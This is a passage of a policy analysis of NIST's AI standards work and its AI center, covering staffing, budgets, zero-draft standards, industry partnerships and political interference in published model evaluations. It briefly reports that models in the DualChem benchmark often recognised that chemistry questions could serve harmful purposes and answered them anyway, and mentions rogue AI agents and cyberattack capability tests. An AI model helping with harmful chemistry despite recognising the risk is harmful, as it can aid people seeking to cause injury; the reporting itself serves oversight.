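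Limited capacity may have affected which industries NIST worked on. The Action Plan named healthcare, energy and agriculture as examples. By March, NIST was designing pilot projects in cybersecurity and manufacturing, where it could use its existing contacts, and was co-hosting online discussions about healthcare, finance and education. It listed nothing on energy or agriculture, but it was free to choose other industries, so it had not failed a task. Either a shortage of staff or a need to move quickly could explain why it started where it already had contacts.

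### The zero drafts

NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 because people wanted AI standards sooner and wanted a wider range of experts to help write them. These aims conflict because more participants usually mean more disagreements to settle.

Before a standards body takes up the work, NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. NIST then submits the draft to the standards body as a proposal, which the committee can change or decline to take up. The project could save time if committee members start with a document that many of the interested parties have already corrected.

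NIST considered four topics and chose two: public documentation of AI models and datasets, and AI testing. NIST (2025) collected comments on the testing outline until September 12, 2025. Comments on NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) were due on October 17, during that year's government shutdown. The documentation draft came out in July 2026, about 16 months after the project began, and comments closed on September 16, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Testing was still an outline when NIST last updated the project's web page at the end of July.

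The documentation draft lists information that developers should or could publish. For example, a developer might state where a dataset came from, what it covers and which uses it is unsuitable for. Buyers can more easily compare models from companies that follow the same list.

Testing is probably taking longer because it is harder to standardize. A list of fields can apply to many kinds of AI, but a test for a medical chatbot has little in common with one for a warehouse robot. NIST's ranking of topics complicates this explanation, because NIST put testing methods and metrics among those that urgently needed standards and were ready for them. It put test datasets in a second group that needed more scientific work first, and explaining how AI systems reach their results in a third that needed much more.

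A shortage of drafters could also explain why one document came before the other. Dunietz's slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, identify him as the lead of NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group, but neither the slides nor the project's web page gives the number of people working on the drafts. The AI program's 82 planned FTE are not a useful upper limit, because they include model testers and researchers, and people from other programs may also help.

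Even a finished testing draft would not contain a detailed test. NIST has planned it as a general framework for deciding what to test and how, and has said it will not focus on specific methods. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a similarly general document, which gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on a single test for everyone. NIST has thus chosen to be general partly because AI has so many uses. More staff could write additional tests for particular uses, but a general method would still be needed.

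NIST chose to leave out two of the four topics, the terms for parts of an AI system and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. It says it based this choice on public comments and a wish to avoid duplicating other standards projects, and it may revisit both topics if the pilot continues. Limited staff may be why it narrowed the project, but a pilot is small by design.

It is too early to know whether zero drafts speed up standards development. The total time must include the 16 months before the first full draft. If a standard normally takes a committee 36 months and a zero draft cuts that to 24, the whole process takes 40 months, four more than before. The project would then have missed its aim of speed, though it would still have brought in more people and perhaps improved the text.

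### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In early 2026 the AI center launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that can act with little supervision. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative's three parts are helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and studying agents' security and identity.

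If a company's AI agent asks a bank to move money, the bank needs to identify the agent and know who it works for and whether that person allowed the transfer. A password shared by 20 agents would not give the bank that information.

The initiative began by collecting comments. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) listed three deadlines within four weeks: March 9 for comments on agent security, March 20 for submissions on barriers to adopting AI, and April 2 for comments on an identity paper. By late March, NIST had received about 400 submissions on security and had held a workshop on how to classify the tools that agents use. At one hour each, reading the security submissions would take one employee about ten weeks of full-time work before any guidance was written.

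Much of the later output on agents came from NIST's cybersecurity staff, and not all of it formally belongs to the initiative:

- In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.
- The same month, NIST and two security agencies listed ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that go wrong, from preparation to reporting. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, covered the list.
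- On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents. Comments are open until December 18.

These documents can help a standards committee, but none is a standard for agents. The lack of a standard is not yet a sign of failure, since the first zero draft took longer than the initiative has existed. A common vocabulary is also a sensible place to start, because two laboratories cannot compare their results if they use "hijacking" for different attacks.

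In its description of the initiative, NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no dates or staffing figure. In March, it still listed guidelines on agent security as upcoming work. Even NIST would find it difficult to count the initiative's staff, because the center shares the work with the Information Technology Laboratory and expects help from other agencies.

NIST can evidently still respond to a new subject within months. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on November 2, reports on a May meeting that drew more than 400 people to discuss attacks on AI systems and harms from their malfunction or misuse. It mainly identifies further work, including an update to NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and new resources for model developers. Organizing a discussion and reporting on it takes less specialized labor than inventing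 and validating a test, so an agency with few scientists could publish often and still make slow progress on measurement.

### What a place on a committee costs

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in a joint committee of two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Bolstering American Leadership in Standards* (Evans and Leaman, 2026) explains that each country has one vote in such bodies. NIST's scientists must first persuade other Americans, including company engineers, and then help persuade other countries. In some other standards bodies, individuals or organizations take part directly.

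In March 2026, NIST listed 15 ISO and IEC projects it was contributing to, counting a series on AI testing as one. They range from definitions of AI terms to the reliability and security of AI systems. A NIST employee edits one of them, a common format for reporting AI incidents. An editor has to deal with every proposed change. If there are 300 comments and each takes ten minutes, the editor needs 50 hours before the committee meets to discuss them.

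NIST does not publish the cost of each project, but its budget allows a rough estimate. The standards specialist in the FY2027 request would cost about $197,000 a year in salary and benefits. If an employee at that cost spent one day a week on a project and attended two overseas meetings a year at $4,000 each, the project would cost about $47,000 a year.

| Illustrative annual cost | One project | 15 projects |
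|---|---|---|
| Staff time | $39,000 | $591,000 |
| Travel | $8,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $47,000 | $711,000 |

Taking part in committees for all 15 projects would cost about 1.3 percent of the FY2026 AI line, or roughly a quarter of the $2.75 million that the center spends for each public evaluation report it expects to publish. Keeping one expert on the same project for three years would cost about $142,000, but NIST would lose part of the benefit if that person left halfway through and a replacement had to learn the history of every dispute.

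Travel could still be a tight limit because managers control it separately. NIST's AI, quantum and biotechnology programs together spent $1.3 million on travel in FY2025, according to NIST. That is about $4,100 per FTE, enough for roughly one overseas trip each under the assumption above. Trips for the 15 AI projects would take 9 percent of the total. Online meetings reduce the expense, but meeting in person allows informal conversations between sessions, which can settle arguments that would otherwise last for months.

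The research that experts draw on in standards committees takes more resources than the committee work itself. A committee can quickly agree that a chatbot test should use "enough" questions, but finding out whether 200 are enough requires experiments. Those experiments need the same scientists and computers as the rest of NIST's AI work.

Congress increased NIST's funding in FY2023 to strengthen American participation in standards for emerging technologies. NIST uses the increase for a program where employees can propose research, committee work or help with adopting finished standards. In June 2026, Evans and Leaman listed a "resource gap analysis" as still in development, under plans to train more people for standards work, so NIST had apparently not yet determined how large the shortage was.

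### Two queues outside AI

A shortage is easier to see in two of NIST's cybersecurity services than in its AI guidance, because the services' work arrives from outside NIST and waits in a queue.

The National Vulnerability Database is a public catalog of software flaws. Its analysts add details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects, so that organizations can decide what to repair first. From early 2024 new entries arrived faster than NIST processed them, and the backlog grew to thousands. The backlog began before the 2025 departures from the Computer Security Division, which manages the database, but those departures may have made it harder to clear.

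NIST cannot control how many flaws other people find. If 3,000 arrive each month and its analysts can process 2,500, the backlog grows by 6,000 a year even if nobody leaves. To keep up, NIST could hire analysts, speed up the work or add less information to minor entries. The database has some protection when funding lapses. A shutdown notice on NIST's *Executive Order 14306* web page listed it among the services that would continue to be updated.

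The second service checks the encryption in products that the American and Canadian governments buy. Laboratories test a product, and NIST then reviews the evidence, which can run to hundreds of pages. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that the last 30 validations took an average of 348 days. Yet the backlog had fallen to about six months.

Both figures can be right. A product that NIST approved in January 2026 after 348 days entered the process early in 2025, when the queue may have been longer. The average also includes the review as well as the wait.

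Hawes, the program's manager, said that the improvement came "in spite of the loss" of staff. NIST had relied on people to read the documents and now wants automation to cut the process to days. In a hypothetical case with 300 products waiting, NIST would need six months to clear the backlog at 50 a month. If it lost a fifth of its reviewers but software halved the time each review takes, it could finish 80 a month and clear the backlog in less than four months. It would be faster still with the lost reviewers, which was Hawes's point. A change in the backlog alone therefore does not prove that a program has enough staff or that cuts made the backlog grow.

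AI guidance has no comparable queue. No customer has an application waiting, so a document that NIST never starts does not appear in any count of late work. At his January 2026 briefing, Stine said the Information Technology Laboratory had shifted its remaining resources to a narrower set of priorities after its staff losses. The constraints were "forcing a very focused discussion", he said.

AI was among those priorities, so it was more likely to gain from this choice than to lose. The choice probably displaced work elsewhere in the laboratory, though CyberScoop did not identify that work. Managers still saw recruitment as a problem in AI. At the end of their March presentation on AI, they asked NIST's outside advisers how the agency could hire talented AI researchers faster.

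## Who makes up the shortfall, and does that threaten NIST's independence?

NIST makes up for missing staff and money with help from companies, universities, other federal agencies, contractors and outside research centers. It depends most on the developers of AI models, because only they can give it access to models they have not released. A larger budget would let NIST rely less on companies to write the tests, but it would still depend on developers for that access.

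Some of this help saves NIST money, as when a company pays the salary of a scientist it sends to a NIST consortium. Contractors only save NIST from hiring, since it still has to pay them. Developers do not appear to pay for tests of their models. NIST's FY2027 budget papers show no reimbursable income (payments from customers or other agencies for particular work) for AI, though other NIST programs earn such income.

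| Source of help | Who pays | Who does the work | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Members and NIST each cover their own costs | Members and NIST staff | NIST controls members' statements about it |
| Agreements with developers | Developers supply models; NIST pays its testers | The AI center and other agencies | Unclear |
| Borrowed experts | Probably their home agencies | The experts and the center's staff | The government |
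| Contractors | NIST | Contractors | Usually NIST |
| AI centers run by MITRE | NIST | MITRE, with NIST, companies and universities | Unclear |

### The consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the consortium began work in January 2024. It brought together more than 280 organizations, according to NIST. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets an agency share staff time and equipment with an outside partner but not pay the partner. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models.

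In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited more organizations to join. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published that July, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, so they had apparently slowed or stopped. One of the six task groups is working on the zero draft about AI testing, and another is restarting the consortium's work on chemical and biological security.

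Unpaid help still takes work to manage. NIST vets every applicant, and a member cannot add anyone to its team, even briefly, until NIST amends the agreement. Existing members also had to sign an amendment after the name change. If each took two hours, 280 amendments would take one employee 14 weeks.

NIST tightly controls what members can tell the public about the consortium. Members may use one approved paragraph, which states that NIST does not endorse any product, and may share social media posts only if NIST wrote the original. Those who plan an op-ed are to send NIST the draft for clearance. These rules make it harder for a company to advertise its membership as a NIST endorsement. They could also discourage a university member from criticizing a task group in public.

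The large number of members makes it hard for any single company to dominate. But NIST selects qualified applicants first come, first served, and the membership list is a poor guide to influence. If 60 organizations join a task group and eight of them send people who draft text, those eight will have the most influence, and large companies can most easily spare the staff for that work.

### Models from developers, experts from other agencies

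The AI center made its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. When it added three more developers in May 2026, then-director Chris Fall said the collaborations "help us scale our work".

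The agreements let the center examine a model before its public release, but only with the developer's consent. NIST said that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but did not explain whether a developer may review a report or delay its publication. Outsiders can see that the arrangement produces evaluations, but it is much harder for them to judge how the developers' wishes affect that work.

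The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration nevertheless declined to produce key documents in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

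Other agencies lend the center people as well as secure rooms. Their experts can take part in evaluations and give regular feedback through the taskforce that the center leads. Borrowing a nuclear weapons specialist from the Department of Energy for two weeks is far easier than recruiting one. Such an expert has no commercial stake in the result, but the home agency can recall them at any time. Security agencies may also prefer to keep secret some findings that NIST would rather publish.

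### Contractors and MITRE's centers

Contractors are most useful when NIST has money but cannot hire. NIST normally decides what a contractor works on and what happens to the results, so contracting gives outsiders less influence than a voluntary partnership does. But NIST still needs employees who know enough to write the contract and recognize poor work.

NIST also handed over more of the management in December 2025, when MITRE (2025), a nonprofit, announced that it would operate two new AI centers for the agency, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST is investing $20 million in them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*. That is twice the annual budget of NIST's own AI center, though the $20 million may cover more than one year.

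The investment may explain part of the steep rise in outside services that NIST planned for FY2026. MITRE can also recruit without being bound by the federal hiring freeze or pay scale. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced that the two centers would carry out its two efforts under the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up innovation with AI.

MITRE does not compete with AI developers, so it has less reason than a developer to want an easy test. But the centers have conflicting purposes, because they are supposed to evaluate AI technology and also help manufacturers and infrastructure operators adopt it. A team whose success depends on adoption may be slow to publicize a finding that would discourage buyers.

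### DualChem

The AI center's partnership with Scale shows in more detail how NIST and a company can divide the work. Scale builds AI tests and supplies data for training models. The center and Scale signed a research agreement in February 2025, and its first product, the DualChem benchmark, came out 20 months later. DualChem measures how AI models respond to chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, and how much the models help people answer them.

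Scale had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, FedScoop reported. Experts from the AI center and elsewhere in the government then advised on the scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026). Chemists wrote 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Scale tested more than 30 models and published the findings. Because the law does not let an agency pay its partner under such an agreement, Scale presumably covered its own costs.

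The models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on their own and 48 percent with a model's help. Models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

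The government chose the field and got a test that it had not staffed or funded on its own. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions. But the people who write a test have already made some of those decisions, such as what counts as a substantive answer or a severe risk. The government's experts had input on the categories, but Scale controlled more of the detail.

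Scale also has commercial interests in the result. Fenkell said Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, and a successful first benchmark would help it win that work. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement. None of this shows that Scale biased DualChem, and the test's findings are not favorable to developers. But an agency that uses the test to compare Meta's models with a competitor's would have good reason to check the questions and grading for itself.

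Scale keeps the test data private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. This makes the scores more meaningful but harder for outsiders to check. The government could guard against leaks with a second set of questions that no company has seen, like the exclusive data that Kelley reported in NIST's own evaluation platform.

ABC News reported that the center has stopped publishing its research, so the public may learn about joint work mainly from the company involved.

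### The 2023 letter

Members of the House Science Committee raised similar concerns before the AI center had its first appropriation. In December 2023 they wrote to NIST to question its reliance on outside groups and the research awards it planned to make through the new institute. They also argued that the government was rushing NIST into defining standards while research on testing was at an early stage. Their letter described "significant disagreement" among experts even about how to define safety problems, according to AIPressRoom's *America's Big AI Safety Plan Faces a Budget Crunch*, a repost of a WIRED article.

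The letter did not name the intended award recipients. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a reworded copy of a Politico report, cites two people with knowledge of the plans who said that one was RAND, a research organization. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of work that had not passed peer review. A RAND spokeswoman accused the committee of misrepresentation.

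NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it "will respond through the appropriate channels". On December 19 NIST asked outside experts and companies for information on how to evaluate AI models. This was a more open way to get advice, but it is unclear whether the letter prompted it.

The members' complaint about research awards was partly about quality. The fewer specialists an agency has, the more it needs outside research and the harder it finds it to judge whether that research is good. Open competition and independent review would help, but NIST would need staff to run the competition, find qualified reviewers and read their reviews.

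### When the tested help to write the tests

A company can make a test easier without doing anything that looks improper. Suppose a medical chatbot gets 5 percent of answers wrong with one attempt at each question. A developer on the drafting committee proposes three attempts, with credit if any of them is right, because patients often ask again. If the errors were independent, the failure rate would drop to about 0.01 percent without any change to the chatbot. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the drop would be smaller. But a patient who gets three different answers may not know which to believe, and the committee needs someone with the time and expertise to point that out.

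Competition among developers gives some protection, since each has reason to oppose a rule that favors a rival, but it does not help when they all want the same thing, such as a lenient pass mark or a long delay before publication.

The access agreements create a less visible pressure. A developer that disliked an evaluation could give the center its next model later, or not at all. Staff who want that model might soften a report without being asked. No developer is known to have delayed or withheld a model for this reason, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because access is voluntary and the reports are unpublished.

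The usual reply is that NIST would need the developers' help however much money it had. They have the models and much of the computing power, and they employ many of the people who understand how the systems work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face pointed out in the WIRED article that NIST has "significantly fewer resources" than the leading developers. Jernite's colleague Margaret Mitchell said that companies' growing secrecy makes measurement harder, which a larger budget alone would not fix.

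NIST worked with industry before the 2023 executive order expanded its duties. Microsoft and Anthropic took part in discussions of its risk management framework, as did the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. Federal policy favors standards written by private bodies, so companies would have a role even if NIST could afford to write every draft.

This reply is convincing about access to unreleased models but much weaker about writing and grading the tests. If each question in a benchmark like DualChem took a chemist ten hours to write and a reviewer two hours to check, at $100 an hour, 600 questions would cost $720,000, or about 7 percent of the center's annual budget. Running the models and testing human participants would add to the cost, but an agency with enough money and staff could do all of this and use a company's questions only to check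 its own.

The center already has more freedom with models that anyone can download. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the company could not punish a bad review by withholding the model. The center has published reports on DeepSeek's models, while many of its evaluations of unreleased American models remain private. Its dependence on companies for access to unreleased models may be part of the reason, but the administration also instructed NIST to evaluate Chinese models, and findings about unreleased products are more sensitive.

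### A foundation that could take private gifts

Some supporters of NIST want to bring in more private money through a separate nonprofit. The Federation of American Scientists argued in *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* that a foundation could act faster than NIST, which is bound by federal purchasing and pay rules. The foundation could offer fellowships that compete with company salaries, pay for rapid evaluations of new AI systems, and hold prize competitions for better benchmarks.

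The model is the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. That averages roughly $75 million a year, more than NIST's AI budget line. A NIST foundation would probably raise much less, because more donors want to fight disease than to improve measurement. But even a tenth as much per year would equal three quarters of the AI center's budget.

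Gifts to existing foundations have raised concerns about donors' influence on research. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain injury study it was funding through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. Coca-Cola also drew criticism for giving the CDC's foundation money for research on obesity and diet. A gift from an AI developer to pay for AI testing would raise the same concern.

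The federation proposed safeguards under which donors would have no authority over projects, would have to disclose their interests, and would be named in the foundation's financial reports. Auditors would check the accounts, and an advisory board would include people from universities, government and advocacy groups as well as industry.

These rules would stop a donor from choosing the researchers or hiding a gift. They would do less to stop a foundation from avoiding an awkward subject in the hope of another donation. The proposal is also ambiguous about how far donors could direct their money. It rules out gifts in return for a "specific project focus", yet it refers to projects that donors "would like to fund". Refusing money from any company whose models NIST tests would be a clearer rule. Philanthropists could still give, though some also have ties to the industry. The federation's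 examples of large donors to AI work include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill in June 2024 to create the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) describes the foundation as independent and similar to those of other science agencies. Stevens tied the proposal to the funding shortfall, saying that recent budgets "have not fully funded" NIST's work, according to MeriTalk's *House Bill to Establish Foundation to Support NIST Partnerships*.

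That Congress ended without passing the bill. Stevens and Obernolte reintroduced it on April 1, 2025, and two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a companion bill (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation*, 2025). AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* lists four Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors in the House, but no action since the bill's introduction. Party opposition is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. Obernolte's later bill on the AI center cleared the House Science Committee in a week, which suggests that the foundation is a lower priority. Unless Congress passes the foundation bill by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

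## Did political direction limit the AI center more than money did?

Political direction probably limited the AI center more than money did in 2026, at least in what the center could publish and how much its findings counted. The center had lost two directors by July, and officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing reports on AI models. Its funding was level or rising at the time. But several key facts come only from unnamed sources.

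| Date, 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 20–23 | Collin Burns starts as director and leaves | Commerce confirmed the replacement; unnamed sources describe the White House's role |
| June 2 | Trump orders three other agencies to set up classified tests | Official |
| June 9 | Press reports a halt to the center's public evaluations | Unnamed sources |
| July | The center publishes assessments of two Chinese models | Official |
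| July 20 | Chris Fall resigns as director; Arvind Raman becomes acting director | Official |
| September 29 | Trump signs the renaming order and presents an accord with companies | Official |
| October 12 | Press reports that three senior staff will answer to White House officials | Unnamed officials |
| November 8 | Press reports an informal link to a White House office | Unnamed former officials |
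| November 24 | The center publishes draft guidance on uplift | Official |

### Two directors in three months

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House forced Burns out that Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions.

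The Commerce Department gave a vaguer account. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official there thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department's statement praised Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, but gave no reason for dropping Burns.

Lack of money cannot explain this episode. Government pay makes it hard to recruit from the leading developers, but the center had managed to do so before it lost Burns. The loss may have discouraged other candidates, since many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked for a company that could fall out with the White House.

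Fall's departure is harder to interpret. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios in July that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in its April statement the department had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Axios reported that Fall had resigned but gave no reason.

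Raman, who had become NIST's director on June 30, took over as acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that the center still had none. NIST's list of AI news in early December has no announcement of one either, but it also omits Fall's appointment, so this is weak evidence. Low pay could be making the post hard to fill, as could what happened to the last two people who held it.

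### The halt in published evaluations

The center's work seemed to be growing in early May, when it had just signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier focus on rapid innovation. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

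On June 2, Trump signed an order calling for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized the Journal's story, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials.

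The reported reason was officials' fear that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On the record, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of how a safeguard failed but a weaker one to withhold overall scores, some of which the center kept publishing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8 but cites the Chinese company's market value on July 17, so it came out at least five weeks after the Journal's report. On July 23 the center and its British counterpart released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack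 on a company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5.

Either the halt had exceptions or officials approved these two reports. Both covered Chinese models that were, or soon would be, available for anyone to download, and both found that the models were behind the best American ones.

The GLM-5.2 report is also the best public evidence that the center had results it did not release separately. Its appendix gives scores on nine benchmarks for the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a test of building attacks against browser software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. The center apparently published the Mythos Preview figures only for comparison with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. A separate report on Mythos Preview would have needed more writing but not much new testing.

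But the center may never have planned such a report, because it kept most of its evaluations private even before the reported halt. Its agreements with developers may require that.

### Did staff losses cause it?

Staff losses could explain a drop in publication without any political decision. ABC News reported that people had left the center but did not say how many or when. If the center's best testers left over the summer, it might have had little to publish by autumn.

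This explanation fits the months after August better than June. The unit produced a 21-page report and a joint evaluation with the British in July, so it had not run out of testers in June. The Journal's sources also described an instruction, and they expected internal testing to continue.

ABC's statement that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad. In October, NSA (2026) announced that it, the center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued practices for handling AI incidents. The center then published a draft on evaluating uplift on November 24. It does seem to have stopped publishing reports on particular models. NIST's news list has none after the Kimi K3 report, but the list also omits the GLM-5.2 report and could be missing another.

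The autumn publications show that the center could still write and release documents without a permanent director. It may still have been short of testers, because writing guidance and testing models require partly different staff.

The subject of censorship also disappeared from the evaluations. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the center was to study whether Chinese models censor their answers or repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish its findings "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, covered censorship. The GLM-5.2 report covers general ability, cyberattacks, agent security and safeguards, but not censorship. Khanna asked Lutnick whether the center would test for censorship again.

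The omission may have followed a private instruction, or the center's staff may have thought cyberattacks more urgent. Cost is an unlikely reason, because the center presumably still had its questions from 2025. Announced policy does not explain the omission either, since the president's plan called for this work.

### Questions from both parties

Republican Senator Budd had raised the matter of the missing reports by late June, before the August date ABC gives for Congress's questions about them. In a letter, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that the center's findings help outside researchers and make businesses aware of flaws in Chinese models.

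On August 4 a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it assesses advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026). Nine days later Khanna wrote to ask for the specific justification for blocking the center's reports, and set a deadline of September 1. In November the White House did not respond to ABC's specific questions about the center.

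### Other agencies get the classified tests

The June order told the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to Budd's letter. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

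A lack of resources explains this decision better than it explains the others. The NSA has far more secure computers and experts in attacking networks than a small unit at NIST could afford. If Congress had built up the center years earlier, the White House might have had less reason to look elsewhere.

The other two choices do not fit that explanation as well. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center. The Treasury is not an obvious place to test software, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, had considerable influence over AI policy. The Journal described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross.

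Reuters reported that the center plays a role in the finished testing framework, but it is hard to tell what that role is. The government released 132 pages of records after the Protect Democracy Project sued, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they left most of the framework undisclosed.

The center also seems to have had little influence when the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, it appears to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, but Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others fought over the decision with little regard for the results. Transformer described the center as "sidelined", although the publication's two unnamed sources said that testing and research continued as before. A larger budget would have given those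 officials more findings, but they might not have used them.

### The September accord and the link to the White House

On September 29, alongside the renaming order, the White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC reported, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

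The center would be a natural monitor because it already has testing agreements with several developers. The administration has not publicly given it that role, and if it did, the center's small staff would quickly become a serious limit.

Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It also includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Eight days later, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross.

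An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been in April, the month Burns lost the job.

In November ABC, citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which the center's officials were to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages. In late November NIST's web page for the center still presented it as part of NIST, with the lead on unclassified evaluations, and mentioned no new line of authority.

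Changing whom three people report to neither costs nor saves much money, so a tight budget does not explain the move. The coordination problem is plausible, since the center's tests seem to have mattered little in the dispute over Mythos. But the new arrangement could lead officials to take the center's findings more seriously or lead the center to produce findings that officials prefer.

Critics told ABC they feared that officials might alter or mute findings on cybersecurity or biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others thought that being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

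The evidence about the two officials named in the October report is mixed. Cairncross reportedly helped to stop the center's publications, while Kratsios had argued in July for giving it more resources. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. At least one large developer, OpenAI, had publicly urged the government to strengthen the center.

Congress would still have to provide any extra money. The administration made its FY2027 request for the center before the reported move, which suggests that it wanted a larger center under closer control.

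### What money would have changed

Transformer put the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting its appropriation and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund spread over two years. The General Services Administration runs that fund, so the $4.3 million the agency gave NIST in FY2025 may have been part of the same loan.

The British institute still had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, and its work was more visible. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the American center. With a larger staff, the center would probably have found more. It may also have found some that it reported only privately.

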